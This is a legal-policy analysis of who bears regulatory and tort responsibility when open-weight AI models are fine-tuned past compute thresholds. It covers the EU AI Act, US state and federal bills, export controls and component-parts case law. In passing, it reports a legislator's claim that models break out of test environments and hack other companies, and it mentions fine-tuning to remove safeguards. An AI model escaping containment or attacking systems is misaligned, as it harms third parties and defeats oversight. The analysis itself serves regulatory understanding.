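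### The open-source exemption

Because the released model is below 10^25 FLOP, its developer can also use the Act's exemption for free and open-source models. The developer then doesn't have to provide technical documentation to the authorities or to companies that build on the model, or appoint an EU representative if it is based outside the EU. It still has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

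The licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. A developer loses the exemption if it allows only research use, charges companies above a certain number of users, or requires a separate commercial licence. It also loses the exemption if it makes people buy support to use the model or collects their personal data in return for access. The rule on personal data has narrow exceptions for security and for dealings between very small firms. Optional paid services are allowed. In the example, the developer could publish the model and script for free and sell help with running the script, as long as people could use the model without buying that help.

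The exemption thus depends on letting users modify the model, which also lets them carry it over the threshold. A developer could try to forbid further training beyond 10^25, but might lose the exemption. However, the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict use in particularly dangerous applications or fields. It is unclear whether a cap on training would qualify, because it would restrict modification for any purpose, including harmless ones.

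The exemption ends once a model poses systemic risk, and the heavier duties then apply even if the model has a free licence. If the developer had run its script before release, it would have lost the exemption and taken on those duties. By publishing the script and leaving a user to run it, the developer probably keeps the exemption and avoids the heavier duties.

### Testing a model as a misuser would change it

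An evaluation of the released model alone can badly understate what the model will be able to do once users modify it, as OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss showed. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission accepts as a way to show compliance, addresses this for the most advanced models. Its safety and security chapter requires evaluators to be at least as good at drawing out a model's capabilities as the people likely to misuse it, and lists fine-tuning among the methods. Developers' safeguards must also withstand attempts to remove them by fine-tuning, with allowance for how the developer releases the model.

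The Code requires something like a capable misuser's test, but only from companies that sign it, and for models with systemic risk. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other adequate way. Neither requirement covers the developer in the invented example, though it could volunteer. Even for a signatory, the duty to match a misuser's skill may not extend to a full run of 2 × 10^24 operations, because evaluators usually fine-tune a model to bring out what it can nearly do already, which takes much less compute.

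The EU rules offer some reassurance to a developer who fears that such a test would push its own model over the threshold. Compute for purely diagnostic work does not count if it adds nothing to the model's capabilities, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release. A developer that finished training a copy, tested it and deleted it could argue that the released model had gained nothing. The Commission has not addressed this case, but it could easily confirm that the compute used for such a test does not count.

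### Who should answer below one third

Orrick's lawyers instead read the guidelines' silence as suggesting that the original provider remains responsible when a modification stays below one third, even if somebody else made it. They worry that otherwise nobody would update the model's documentation, although fine-tuning on new data can change the model's biases and risks. They make an exception for modifiers who market the model under their own name, because general EU product guidance may treat them as the provider.

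This reading is workable for commercial models. The Act does not require modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done, so Orrick suggests contracts with reporting duties, audit rights, limits on modification and compensation for fines. The reading is much less workable for open weights, because the developer does not know who its users are and, as Orrick warns, could lose the open-source exemption by imposing such terms. The exception for rebranding is also hard to reconcile with the Commission's expectation that few modifiers will become providers, since people routinely publish small fine-tunes under names of their own.

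Williams, Schuett and Anderljung would also regulate mainly the upstream developer, but through new rules that apply before release. They expect regulators will need to require upstream developers to reduce the risks of modification. They would regulate modifiers directly only where modifiers can raise the risk to an unacceptable level, because modifiers are numerous, varied and rarely add much risk. In the example, a pre-release rule might have stopped the developer from publishing the script, or made it test the finished model first. But the rule would have to apply to models somewhat below 10^25, which would create a second threshold with its own margin to exploit.

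*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes "federated compliance", in which the original developer and the modifier share the compliance work, including joint testing of the original and modified models. According to a summary by Endal and colleagues, Hacker and Holweg count fine-tuning, training a small model on a larger one's outputs, removing safeguards by altering parameters, and changing the core architecture as substantial modifications. They usually regard changing settings or instructions, or connecting the model to a collection of documents, as insubstantial. Their approach would cover the low-compute fine-tuning that the one-third test misses, but it could also turn large numbers of hobbyists into providers if regulators applied it by category alone. Sharing the work also requires the two parties to be able to find each other, and the developer and user in the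 example have never been in contact. The paper also discusses liability, which the EU's Product Liability Directive governs separately.

*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) proposes using changes in behaviour, instead of compute, to decide whether a modified model counts as new. The study, written for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, sets out two methods. In the direct method, testers give the original and modified models the same extensive tests. They then compare either the models' capability profiles, meaning how well each does on different kinds of task, or their answers to each question. Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that an average score hides, such as when both models get the same number right but fail on different questions.

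The indirect method takes less work. Testers predict the change in behaviour from facts about the modification, such as the type of fine-tuning and the amounts of compute and data. Researchers would first have to modify models in many ways, measure how much each one's behaviour changed, and find out which facts predicted the change. The one-third criterion is a prediction of this kind. The Commission adopted it because it expected such a large modification to bring a significant change.

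Direct testing would handle the capability variant better than the compute rule does. It would catch a fine-tune that used 0.1% of the original compute but greatly improved a model's hacking, if the tests included hacking. But a large change in behaviour need not be dangerous. A model retrained to answer only in Finnish would behave very differently and pose no new threat. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave the threshold to law and policy, and they do not address when a modified model starts to pose systemic risk. A modifier would also learn the result only after finishing the model, the drawback that led regulators to count compute.

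For high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, a change is not a "substantial modification" if the original provider foresaw it and covered it in its initial assessment. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that model developers might likewise allow in advance for certain kinds and amounts of alteration, but they doubt that anyone can yet put reliable limits on how far fine-tuning will change a model. Setting those limits is easier for the developer in the example, because it wrote the script and could run it.

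Under Article 25 of the Act, anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system, puts their own name on it, or repurposes another system so that it becomes high-risk takes over as provider. The original provider must still cooperate and supply information, unless it clearly specified that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels think tank on regulation, notes that companies with no high-risk products of their own may therefore have to help their customers comply. It adds that the intended purpose and risk class of general-purpose systems can be hard to determine.

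Endal and colleagues call it an open question whether Article 25's focus on risk carries over to modified models. If it did, a change in risk could make the user in the example the new provider, and the upstream developer would owe help with the evaluation. That would be better than having no one responsible, and the developer knows the model best. However, while Article 25 also requires suppliers of tools and components for high-risk systems to agree in writing on the help they will give, it exempts those who publish their tools under a free and open-source licence. The exemption does not cover general-purpose models, so even on this approach the developer might owe help with the weights but not with the completion script.

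## American statutes and bills: counting later versions against the first developer

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required the original developer to take care over versions that others made from its model. The state laws passed since then instead add later training to the original total, but their wording mainly suits a developer that does both the original and the later training. In the invented example, probably nobody would owe a developer's duties for the finished model under California or New York law. The Illinois wording is looser and might cover the user, or even the original developer.

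### SB 1047 and its "derivatives"

SB 1047 applied to "covered models". Until 2027, this meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before releasing one, the developer had to test it and take reasonable care to prevent it from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

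The same duty extended to every "covered model derivative". Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed in some way other than fine-tuning. They also included fine-tuned copies, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In that case the result was a new covered model, and whoever had fine-tuned it became its developer. Otherwise the original developer still owed reasonable care, even if it did not know who had done the fine-tuning.

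A modifier had to pass both figures to take over the role of developer. At the prices used earlier, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $52 million, so the compute figure would have decided most cases at first. The $10 million figure would have mattered only once computing became more than five times cheaper. From then on, small teams that spent less than that would not have become developers, and the original developer would have stayed responsible for larger modifications. Unlike the EU's one-third criterion, the limit did not grow with the size of the original model.

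Opponents objected, correctly, that a developer cannot control what other people do with open weights. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the point that developers lose control once they publish the weights. An open-weight developer could therefore have guaranteed very little about derivatives, and critics feared that the only safe course would be to keep covered models closed.

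The bill made some allowance for this. It required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety, and the shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled. The developer also had to test for the effects of later modifications, which it can do before release. A developer that had attacked its own model as thoroughly as OpenAI later attacked gpt-oss, and found little danger, would have had a good defence. If such a test had shown that a cheap change let the model help someone kill thousands of people, reasonable care might well have meant not publishing the weights. This would seriously restrict open release, but that seems acceptable for a model that dangerous. The objection is more convincing for modification methods that nobody could have foreseen at release.

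Some critics were more worried about uncertainty. *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* collects objections made while the bill was in committee, including many forceful ones from a single week. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that an unelected state board could change the amount of compute at which fine-tuning came under its oversight. Even a small team might then have to hire an auditor to check its work against an ambiguous standard. A compute threshold fixed in the statute largely answers this complaint but goes out of date sooner.

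SB 1047 would not have settled who was responsible in the invented example. A derivative had to come from a covered model, and the model in the US version is below 10^26 operations when the developer releases it. The developer would therefore have owed no duty over copies of it. The user's 2 × 10^25 operations are below the fine-tuning limit, and that limit applied only to fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The finished model might have been a covered model, since its training took 1.1 × 10^26 operations and cost about $190 million in total, but neither party did enough of that training to be its developer. If the original model had instead used 1.01 × 10^26 operations, its developer would have owed reasonable care over the user's version as well.

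Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it focused on the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. California's next law dropped the provisions on derivatives and the duty of care, and relied mainly on publication and reporting requirements.

### One counting clause in three states

California enacted that law, SB 53, in September 2025. New York brought its RAISE Act closer to California's model in 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a bill (JURIST, *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks*, 2026).

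All three laws apply to a "frontier model", a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations. In AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, the operations counted include those from the original training run, any later reinforcement learning or fine-tuning, and "other material modifications the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same clause, as does the engrossed bill (a stage before the signed law) in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

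This prevents a developer from training a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, saving it, and treating the next 2 × 10^25 as a separate and much smaller project. If the developer in the example runs its own script, before or after release, it has trained a frontier model.

When a stranger runs the script, the model's legal compute total depends on who "the developer" is. The term could mean whoever did the original training, in which case a stranger's work never counts and the total stays at 9 × 10^25. It could also mean whoever makes the modification, with the original run counted no matter who performed it, in which case the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the user has produced a frontier model. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, a client briefing from the law firm Latham & Watkins, paraphrases the Illinois clause without the words "the developer". That fits the second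 reading better, but a client briefing is weak evidence of what a court would decide.

In California and New York, the result is probably the same on either reading. The duties fall on a "frontier developer", someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on it to pass the threshold. The upstream developer used 9 × 10^25 operations and the user 2 × 10^25. The upstream developer expected that somebody else might add the rest, but did not necessarily intend to use that compute itself. The finished model may therefore be a frontier model with no frontier developer.

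A regulator could reply that the user "used" the original compute by building on its results. That reading would fill the gap, but anyone who materially changed a published model above 10^26 operations would also become a frontier developer, even if the change took an afternoon on one chip. Legislators presumably wanted to avoid this.

The Illinois bill has no such phrase about the person's own compute. It defines a frontier developer as someone who trains a frontier model, or initiates its training, using enough computing power. If the original run counts no matter who performed it, the user fits this definition fairly well. The upstream developer arguably initiated the training too, although "initiates" more naturally describes someone who starts a run meant to pass the threshold. The looser wording also brings back the problem of the afternoon's work on one chip.

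New York and Illinois also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, so if the developer and the user had planned the second run together, a regulator could treat them as one person who had used 1.1 × 10^26 operations. SB 53 has no comparable definition. It adds up the revenue of companies under common control but doesn't clearly add up their compute, so a California company might argue that a subsidiary's finishing run was not its own.

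| Who adds the compute | California | New York | Illinois (engrossed bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer runs its own script | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| A stranger runs the script | Probably nobody | Probably nobody | Possibly the user, less likely the developer |
| A user runs it under a joint plan with the developer | Unclear | Both, as one "person" | Both, as one "person" |
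| A stranger adds more than 10^26 operations | The stranger | The stranger | The stranger |

The phrase "intends to use" also affects developers that publish a model partway through training. Suppose a company releases a version at 9 × 10^25 operations and plans to continue training its own copy to 1.1 × 10^26. Its plans make it a frontier developer on the day of the release, but the published version is not yet a frontier model, so the company doesn't have to publish a transparency report for it. Users could finish training that version before the company finishes its own.

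New York once had a rule that depended less on compute. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original RAISE Act also covered models made from a frontier model by knowledge distillation (training one model on another's outputs). A distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability with far fewer operations. The 2026 amendment removed this provision, along with a requirement that the model cost more than $100 million in compute. Even the original rule would not have covered a model distilled from the one in the example, because the example model was not a frontier model before the user changed it.

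Hosting sites face little risk under these definitions. In New York, companies that only use, license or host other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A modifier can't rely on this exclusion alone, because fine-tuning the weights goes further than building an application.

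### What happens when the modifier is small

Even if the user in the example counts as a frontier developer, as might happen in Illinois, its duties would be light unless it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

A smaller frontier developer has to publish a short transparency report when it releases the model, giving contact details, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk. It also has to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

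Only large frontier developers have to write and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and publish summaries of the results. The Illinois bill also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Civil penalties in New York and California likewise apply only to large frontier developers. New York's are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A small New York modifier that published no transparency report would break the law but would not face those penalties.

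This gives a large company more reason to leave the last step to someone else. A company with $2 billion in revenue that ran the script itself would owe the full set of duties. If it instead published the model at 9 × 10^25 operations and a small firm ran the script, no state could require more of that firm than a short report and notice of incidents, and nobody would have to assess whether the finished model could help with a biological weapon.

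The legislators included the revenue test because a university group or a small company may be unable to pay for a frontier safety programme. But revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where companies spend investors' money long before they earn much. A start-up could raise $1 billion, spend $175 million of it on a training run just above 10^26 operations and still not be "large", because it had no sales. The test also doesn't measure how dangerous the model is.

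Even the incident-reporting rules would not cover many attacks. If a person used the finished model to shut down a hospital, the event would probably not qualify as a catastrophic cyberattack under these laws, because the definition requires the model to act without meaningful human oversight and to contribute to either more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. The laws separately cover unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury, but an attacker who fine-tunes a model under a free licence has permission to modify it.

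Open releases above the threshold may also have a loophole. Publishing weights normally counts as "deploying" a model, because the definition includes making it available for modification and copying. But the definition excludes making a model available primarily so that a third party can develop or evaluate it. This exception makes sense for contractors and outside testers, but a developer that published an unfinished frontier model for the public to complete might also try to use it. The Illinois bill adds research to the list of exempt purposes.

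California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that models the law leaves out, from smaller companies or behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) lists the choice of which companies to cover among the decisions that will shape the law for years. The department could close part of the gap by recommending that a modifier's compute total include the original training run, with an exception for small changes.

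Rules for counting later versions against the first developer do not determine who must compensate a victim. The RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue, but it leaves their existing rights intact. It also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. An upstream developer could therefore blame whoever modified the model, but a court would have to assess that argument under ordinary liability law.

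### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main regulatory proposals on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the closest to the state laws. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July version counted both the original training run and "any subsequent substantial modification" towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. It defined a frontier developer as any entity in interstate or foreign commerce that had trained a model passing that threshold or initiated its training. The summary does not limit the count to one developer's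 changes or require a person's own compute to pass the threshold.

Under that wording, the finished model in the example is a frontier model. The user is a frontier developer if the final run counts as training the model, which seems the natural reading. The upstream developer could be one too, because it began the training that the user finished. This would avoid the gap in California and New York, but it might make an open-weight developer responsible for runs it neither planned nor knew about. Requiring that the developer knew the likely total would distinguish the developer in the example, which published the exact recipe, from one whose model a stranger happened to extend.

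The July bill also treated tampering more strictly than the states do. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) classes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody dies or is injured. This would help with stolen weights but do little about published ones, since an open licence authorises the modification. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Hashim and colleagues describe the new version as the least prescriptive of the three, with no binding federal safety standards.

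Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before the release of an advanced model. That suits open-weight models, because nobody can recall them after release. But if the developer's model is too small to need approval and a user carries it over the threshold, the first release that needs approval is the user's. An attacker who does this for private use releases nothing, and so would not need approval. The EU's test of placing a model on the market has the same weakness.

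The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. The Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Evaluators at a large company might notice it preparing a model just below a threshold and a script to push the model past it. They would have no similar view of the user, who might be working alone on rented chips.

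The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Jacob Robinson has objected that this would make labs liable for versions that other people later fine-tune. His objection depends on whether a fine-tuned copy is still the lab's model. Hashim and colleagues describe developers as liable for what "their models" do, which could be read either way. If the phrase includes every descendant of a released model, Robinson is right, and a lab could owe damages even after a stranger had extensively retrained its model. If whoever fine-tunes a model counts as the developer of the new version, that person is liable instead and may be unable to pay.

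The word "unintended" may also limit the law's reach. When a person deliberately uses a fine-tuned model to attack a hospital, the model is doing what its user intended, even though the lab didn't intend it. A law aimed at models that behave in ways nobody intended might not apply to this case at all. It would apply more naturally if a fine-tuned agent, told to test one company's network, broke into the hospital's by mistake. In that case Robinson's concern is practical, because it may be hard to tell whether the mistake came from the original training or the fine-tuning. A clear definition of the modifier's role would remove much of the problem, and the sponsors still have time to add one.

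Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer focus their case for the bill on the largest companies. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), published in November before the draft text, Jacobs argues that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies. Maloy wants the builders of the most powerful systems to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use. Beyer invites further comments on the text. Jacobs and Maloy make good arguments for testing before release, and for including modified versions in the tests, since a developer can try likely modifications in advance. These are weaker arguments for holding the developer liable for every modification that a stranger might invent later.

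Trahan has drafted a separate liability bill, the CLAIM Act. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability when their agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, cause harm. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue those developers. Fine-tuning raises the same difficulty here as in the SAFE draft. If a user downloads a model, trains it further and runs it as an agent, either the user or the model's original developer could be described as the agent's developer. Making it easier to sue helps the hospital only if it can tell which of them to sue.

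### Published weights and export controls

Export controls have treated open weights differently. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, again with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. American export regulations generally exempt published information, partly because there is little point in licensing the export of something that anyone abroad can download.

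The rule would not have covered the model in the example, both because it was published and because it was below the threshold. The user could also have published the finished version without a licence. A user who kept that version private and sent it abroad could not have relied on the original's publication alone, because the further training had produced new, unpublished weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply with most of it.

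The government has since used export controls on individual models. Khawam reports that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. It could do this because it had kept control of the weights, unlike the developer in the invented example. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models if applied at the right chokepoints. In the example, the likeliest chokepoint left once the weights are public is the supply of chips on which the user performs the last 2 × 10^25 operations.

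## Component parts: when the maker of a part answers for the whole

Under the new AI laws, a hospital that suffers an attack would mostly have to sue under ordinary tort law. The closest tort rule is the component-parts doctrine, which determines when the maker of a part is liable for harm done by the finished product. The maker of a sound part usually isn't liable, even if it could have foreseen the danger. It can be liable if it helped design the finished product, and some courts also require a maker to give a warning if its product needs a dangerous addition. A developer that publishes a model with a script for finishing it fits these exceptions better than most parts suppliers. The hospital would still have to prove that the finished model was defective, which is harder than proving it was powerful.

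### A sound part in a dangerous machine

In 1996 McArthur Davis, a 25-year-old worker at a microwave-oven factory in Memphis, reached into a metal press to remove a piece of scrap. A colleague restarted the line and the press crushed Davis's hand. Komatsu, which made the press, had fitted it with a light curtain, a device that stops the line when something breaks an infrared beam. But another company, Orii, had designed the line's layout to the factory's specifications and put a robot in the path of the beam, so the line could run only with that light curtain switched off.

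Davis settled with Orii and continued his case against Komatsu. A federal appeals court asked the Tennessee Supreme Court whether the state had a component-parts doctrine. In *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001), the state court answered that it did, as did every other court that had considered the question. It adopted the version in section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a legal treatise that is not itself law but that courts often follow.

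Section 5 applies to anyone in the business of selling or otherwise distributing parts. A supplier is liable for harm caused by the finished product in either of two situations:

- The part is defective in itself, and the defect causes the harm.
- The supplier substantially participates in integrating the part into the design of the product, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm.

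A product can be defective because something went wrong in making it, because its design is unsafe, or because it lacks a necessary warning. A bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack has a manufacturing defect. A press with no guard might have a design defect, even if it works as its engineers intended.

The Restatement's official comments give examples of substantial participation. A supplier might design a part specifically for the finished product, help change the product so that the part will fit, or play a large role in choosing the part. A supplier does not participate substantially just by building a part to the buyer's specifications, giving technical advice about it, or knowing the buyer's plans. In an earlier case that the Tennessee Supreme Court discussed, a furnace maker was not liable when a worker fell into the pit that its customer had left around the furnace. The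 maker knew how the customer meant to install the furnace but had not designed the installation.

Judges defend the rule mainly on grounds of cost and control. If suppliers had to answer for every machine that contained their parts, they would have to hire experts to inspect designs they had no role in. The company that assembles the machine already has that job. One court thought the added expense and the loss of innovation outweighed the benefit of giving injured people another company to sue.

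These reasons apply well to an ordinary open-weight developer, because thousands of people may change its model and it cannot inspect their work. They apply less well to the developer in the invented example, which designed the final training run itself, so it had no one else's design to inspect.

### Raw materials and knowledgeable buyers

A general-purpose model is in some ways more like a raw material than a machine part, because people can use it for so many things. The Restatement's comments treat suppliers of raw materials leniently. A basic material such as sand or kerosene can be contaminated but cannot be defectively designed. If a manufacturer puts it to an unsuitable use, that is the manufacturer's mistake. A supplier that had to warn about every possible end product would need to study many industries, which might cost more than the material was worth.

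The component-parts doctrine does not protect a supplier when its material itself causes the injury. In *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties, Inc.* (2016), a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes from molten metal and dust from plaster, sand and limestone. The suppliers had known and intended that the foundry would use their materials this way. The California Supreme Court held that the doctrine did not apply, because no finished product had hurt him. He still had to prove that the materials were defective or needed warnings. Similarly, an open-weight developer could not use the doctrine if someone ran its model unchanged and the model caused harm.

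A supplier may also be able to rely on a knowledgeable buyer to pass on warnings. The California Supreme Court considered this defence in *Webb v. Special Electric Co., Inc.* (2016). Special Electric had brokered sales of an especially toxic form of asbestos to Johns-Manville, which knew as much about asbestos as any company in the country. William Webb, who handled Johns-Manville's pipes at a warehouse, later developed cancer. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, 18% to Special Electric and the rest to others, and the court upheld Special Electric's liability. A supplier can meet its duty by warning the buyer or by selling to a sufficiently knowledgeable one, but in either case it must reasonably rely on the buyer to warn others. Whether that reliance is reasonable depends on how dangerous the material is, how likely the buyer is to pass on the warning, and whether the supplier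 could feasibly warn users directly.

An open-weight developer would have trouble using this defence, because it doesn't know who its users are or what they understand. But it can easily warn them directly with a notice on the download page.

A warning on the download page could help a company that finishes the model to test its own network and doesn't realise that the model might get into someone else's. It would not protect the hospital from a deliberate attacker, because the attacker already knows that the model is dangerous and the hospital's staff will never see the warning. So the duty to warn, which is the easiest for a developer to meet, is least useful in the case that most worries lawmakers.

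### Dangerous parts that somebody else adds

Companies also sell products to which somebody else later adds a dangerous part. American courts have dealt with this mostly in lawsuits about asbestos on warships.

In *O'Neil v. Crane Co* (2012), the California Supreme Court considered valves and pumps that two companies had sold to the US Navy by 1943 for a ship's steam system. The Navy required asbestos seals inside them and covered the system with asbestos insulation. Patrick O'Neil served on the ship in the 1960s and died of an asbestos-related cancer about 40 years later. By the time he came aboard, the Navy had replaced all the original seals, and neither company had made the replacements or the insulation.

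The court ruled for the companies on both negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. It recognised two exceptions to the rule that a manufacturer is not liable for someone else's product.

The first covers a manufacturer whose own product contributed substantially to the harm. The court's example was a maker of power tools for grinding metal. The harmful dust came from the metal and from other companies' grinding discs, but the tools had no other use, and running them created the dust. The second covers a manufacturer that participated substantially in creating a harmful combination. In the court's example, a company had designed a bin for a specific spot in a factory, close to an exposed rotating shaft that caught a worker's arm.

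Neither exception covered the valves and pumps, which could work without asbestos. In a footnote, the California Supreme Court acknowledged that the case might be stronger against a company whose product needed a defective part to operate, but left that question open.

The US Supreme Court faced the question seven years later in *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). Five companies had supplied pumps, turbines and other equipment to the Navy, often without the asbestos that the equipment needed in order to work as intended. The Navy added the asbestos, and two veterans later developed cancer. By a vote of six to three, the Court held that a manufacturer must warn about a part added later if three conditions are met:

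1. Its product requires the part.
2. The manufacturer knows or has reason to know that the combined product is likely to be dangerous for its intended uses.
3. The manufacturer has no reason to believe that users will realise the danger.

A product "requires" a part if it would be useless without that part. The condition also holds if the manufacturer directs users to add the part, or supplies the product with such a part already in it and knows that users will have to replace it with a similar one.

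The two courts disagree less than their results suggest. Both rejected liability based only on foreseeability, since almost any product can foreseeably be combined with many others. They differ mainly over a manufacturer whose product cannot work as intended without the dangerous addition. *DeVries* requires that manufacturer to warn, while the *O'Neil* court expressed no opinion. *DeVries* is also binding only in maritime law, where courts have traditionally given sailors extra protection. A California court hearing the hospital's case would start from *O'Neil*.

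Justice Gorsuch, who dissented in *DeVries*, thought that only the asbestos supplier should have been required to warn about the asbestos. He wrote that a shopper who buys a butcher's knife expects a warning about the blade but not about undercooked meat. He also asked when an addition is "required" and when it is only preferable. The majority replied that the manufacturer of the main product often knows the finished combination best, while the maker of a part may know only that its part could go into many different products.

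I find the majority more convincing on who knows the finished product, and Gorsuch on how hard the test is to apply. Both points matter when a developer leaves a model for others to finish.

### What a published script changes

The companies in *O'Neil* and *DeVries* were sued over asbestos that others had supplied. In the invented example, the developer itself supplied the addition, and the user contributed only computing power and the decision to go ahead. A closer comparison would be a pump maker that shipped asbestos in a separate box with instructions for fitting it. Even Gorsuch agreed that whoever supplied the asbestos had to warn about it.

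The developer could argue that a dataset and a set of instructions are information, to which American courts generally don't apply product liability. That argument is weaker for the script, because it is working software.

The script is also good evidence of substantial participation. The developer wrote it for this particular model and chose the data, the settings and the amount of training, while the user made no design decisions. That resembles designing a part specifically for the finished product. However, the Restatement's examples all involve a supplier working with the company that assembles the product, and the developer has had no contact with the user. A court might therefore compare the script to technical advice, which is not enough by itself to count as substantial participation. But the main reason for protecting suppliers is that someone else designed the finished product,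 which is not the case here.

Other completion tools are further from participation. Training code that works on any model is like a standard tool, and a paper explaining how to fine-tune models is close to pure advice. A training environment for network attacks, built for the released model and tested with it, would be closer to participation.

The argument that the model "requires" the extra training is harder to make. As released, the model can write, translate and answer questions, so it is far from useless. The hospital would do better to argue that the developer directed users to finish the model, but instructions for an optional step probably don't amount to a direction. The result would change if the developer published a half-trained model that could do little until somebody ran the script. A developer could therefore weaken the case against it under *DeVries* by making the released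 model more useful, though usefulness has no obvious connection with safety.

The second *DeVries* condition may also fail if the finished model is intended for testing a company's own defences, because the model may be safe enough for that use and dangerous only when misused. If the instructions describe the danger, the developer has reason to believe that users will recognise it, which is a problem for the third condition. Even if the hospital met all three conditions, *DeVries* would have required only a warning.

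Sharkey reads the case more broadly. In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), she argues that a manufacturer can be liable for risks that later users create if it had reason to know about them. Her example is a developer that learns that people are fine-tuning its image generator on child sexual abuse material. She suggests that the developer may then have a duty to warn or to build safeguards. But an image generator doesn't require such material, so the example seems to fail the Court's first condition. Sharkey has firmer support in another section of the Restatement, under which a seller may have to warn about serious dangers it discovers after the sale. An open-weight developer can publish such a warning, but it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded.

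To win, the hospital would have to prove participation and show that the integration made the finished model defective. Exceeding 10^25 or 10^26 operations is not a defect, and neither is the ability to find security flaws, which defenders also need. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. The hospital might point to a cheap precaution that the developer left out. If the model could help make biological weapons, the hospital could cite the inexpensive data filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. There is no equally good evidence of a cheap way to keep a model useful for defending networks but useless for attacking them.

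The developer would also argue that the attacker's crime, not the design, caused the harm. This argument is stronger in the compute version of the example, where the developer knew the final number of operations but not what the model would be able to do. It is weaker in the capability-threshold version if trials on a smaller model had already shown a large improvement in hacking.

### Google and Character.AI

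A Florida case that ended before trial tested the doctrine on a language model. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character Technologies, its two founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots.

The founders had worked at Google, where they developed the language model LaMDA. According to the complaint, summarised in the federal court's order in *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Google refused to release LaMDA publicly in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, but encouraged the two engineers to keep developing it. They left that November to form their own company. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing and specialised chips, and in 2024 agreed to a $2.7 billion deal to license the company's model and rehire the founders.

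Garcia claimed that Google was liable as the maker of a component part. Google replied that it had not made or distributed the app. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025), Google also argued that the complaint did not identify any Google part in the app or any substantial participation by Google in integrating one.

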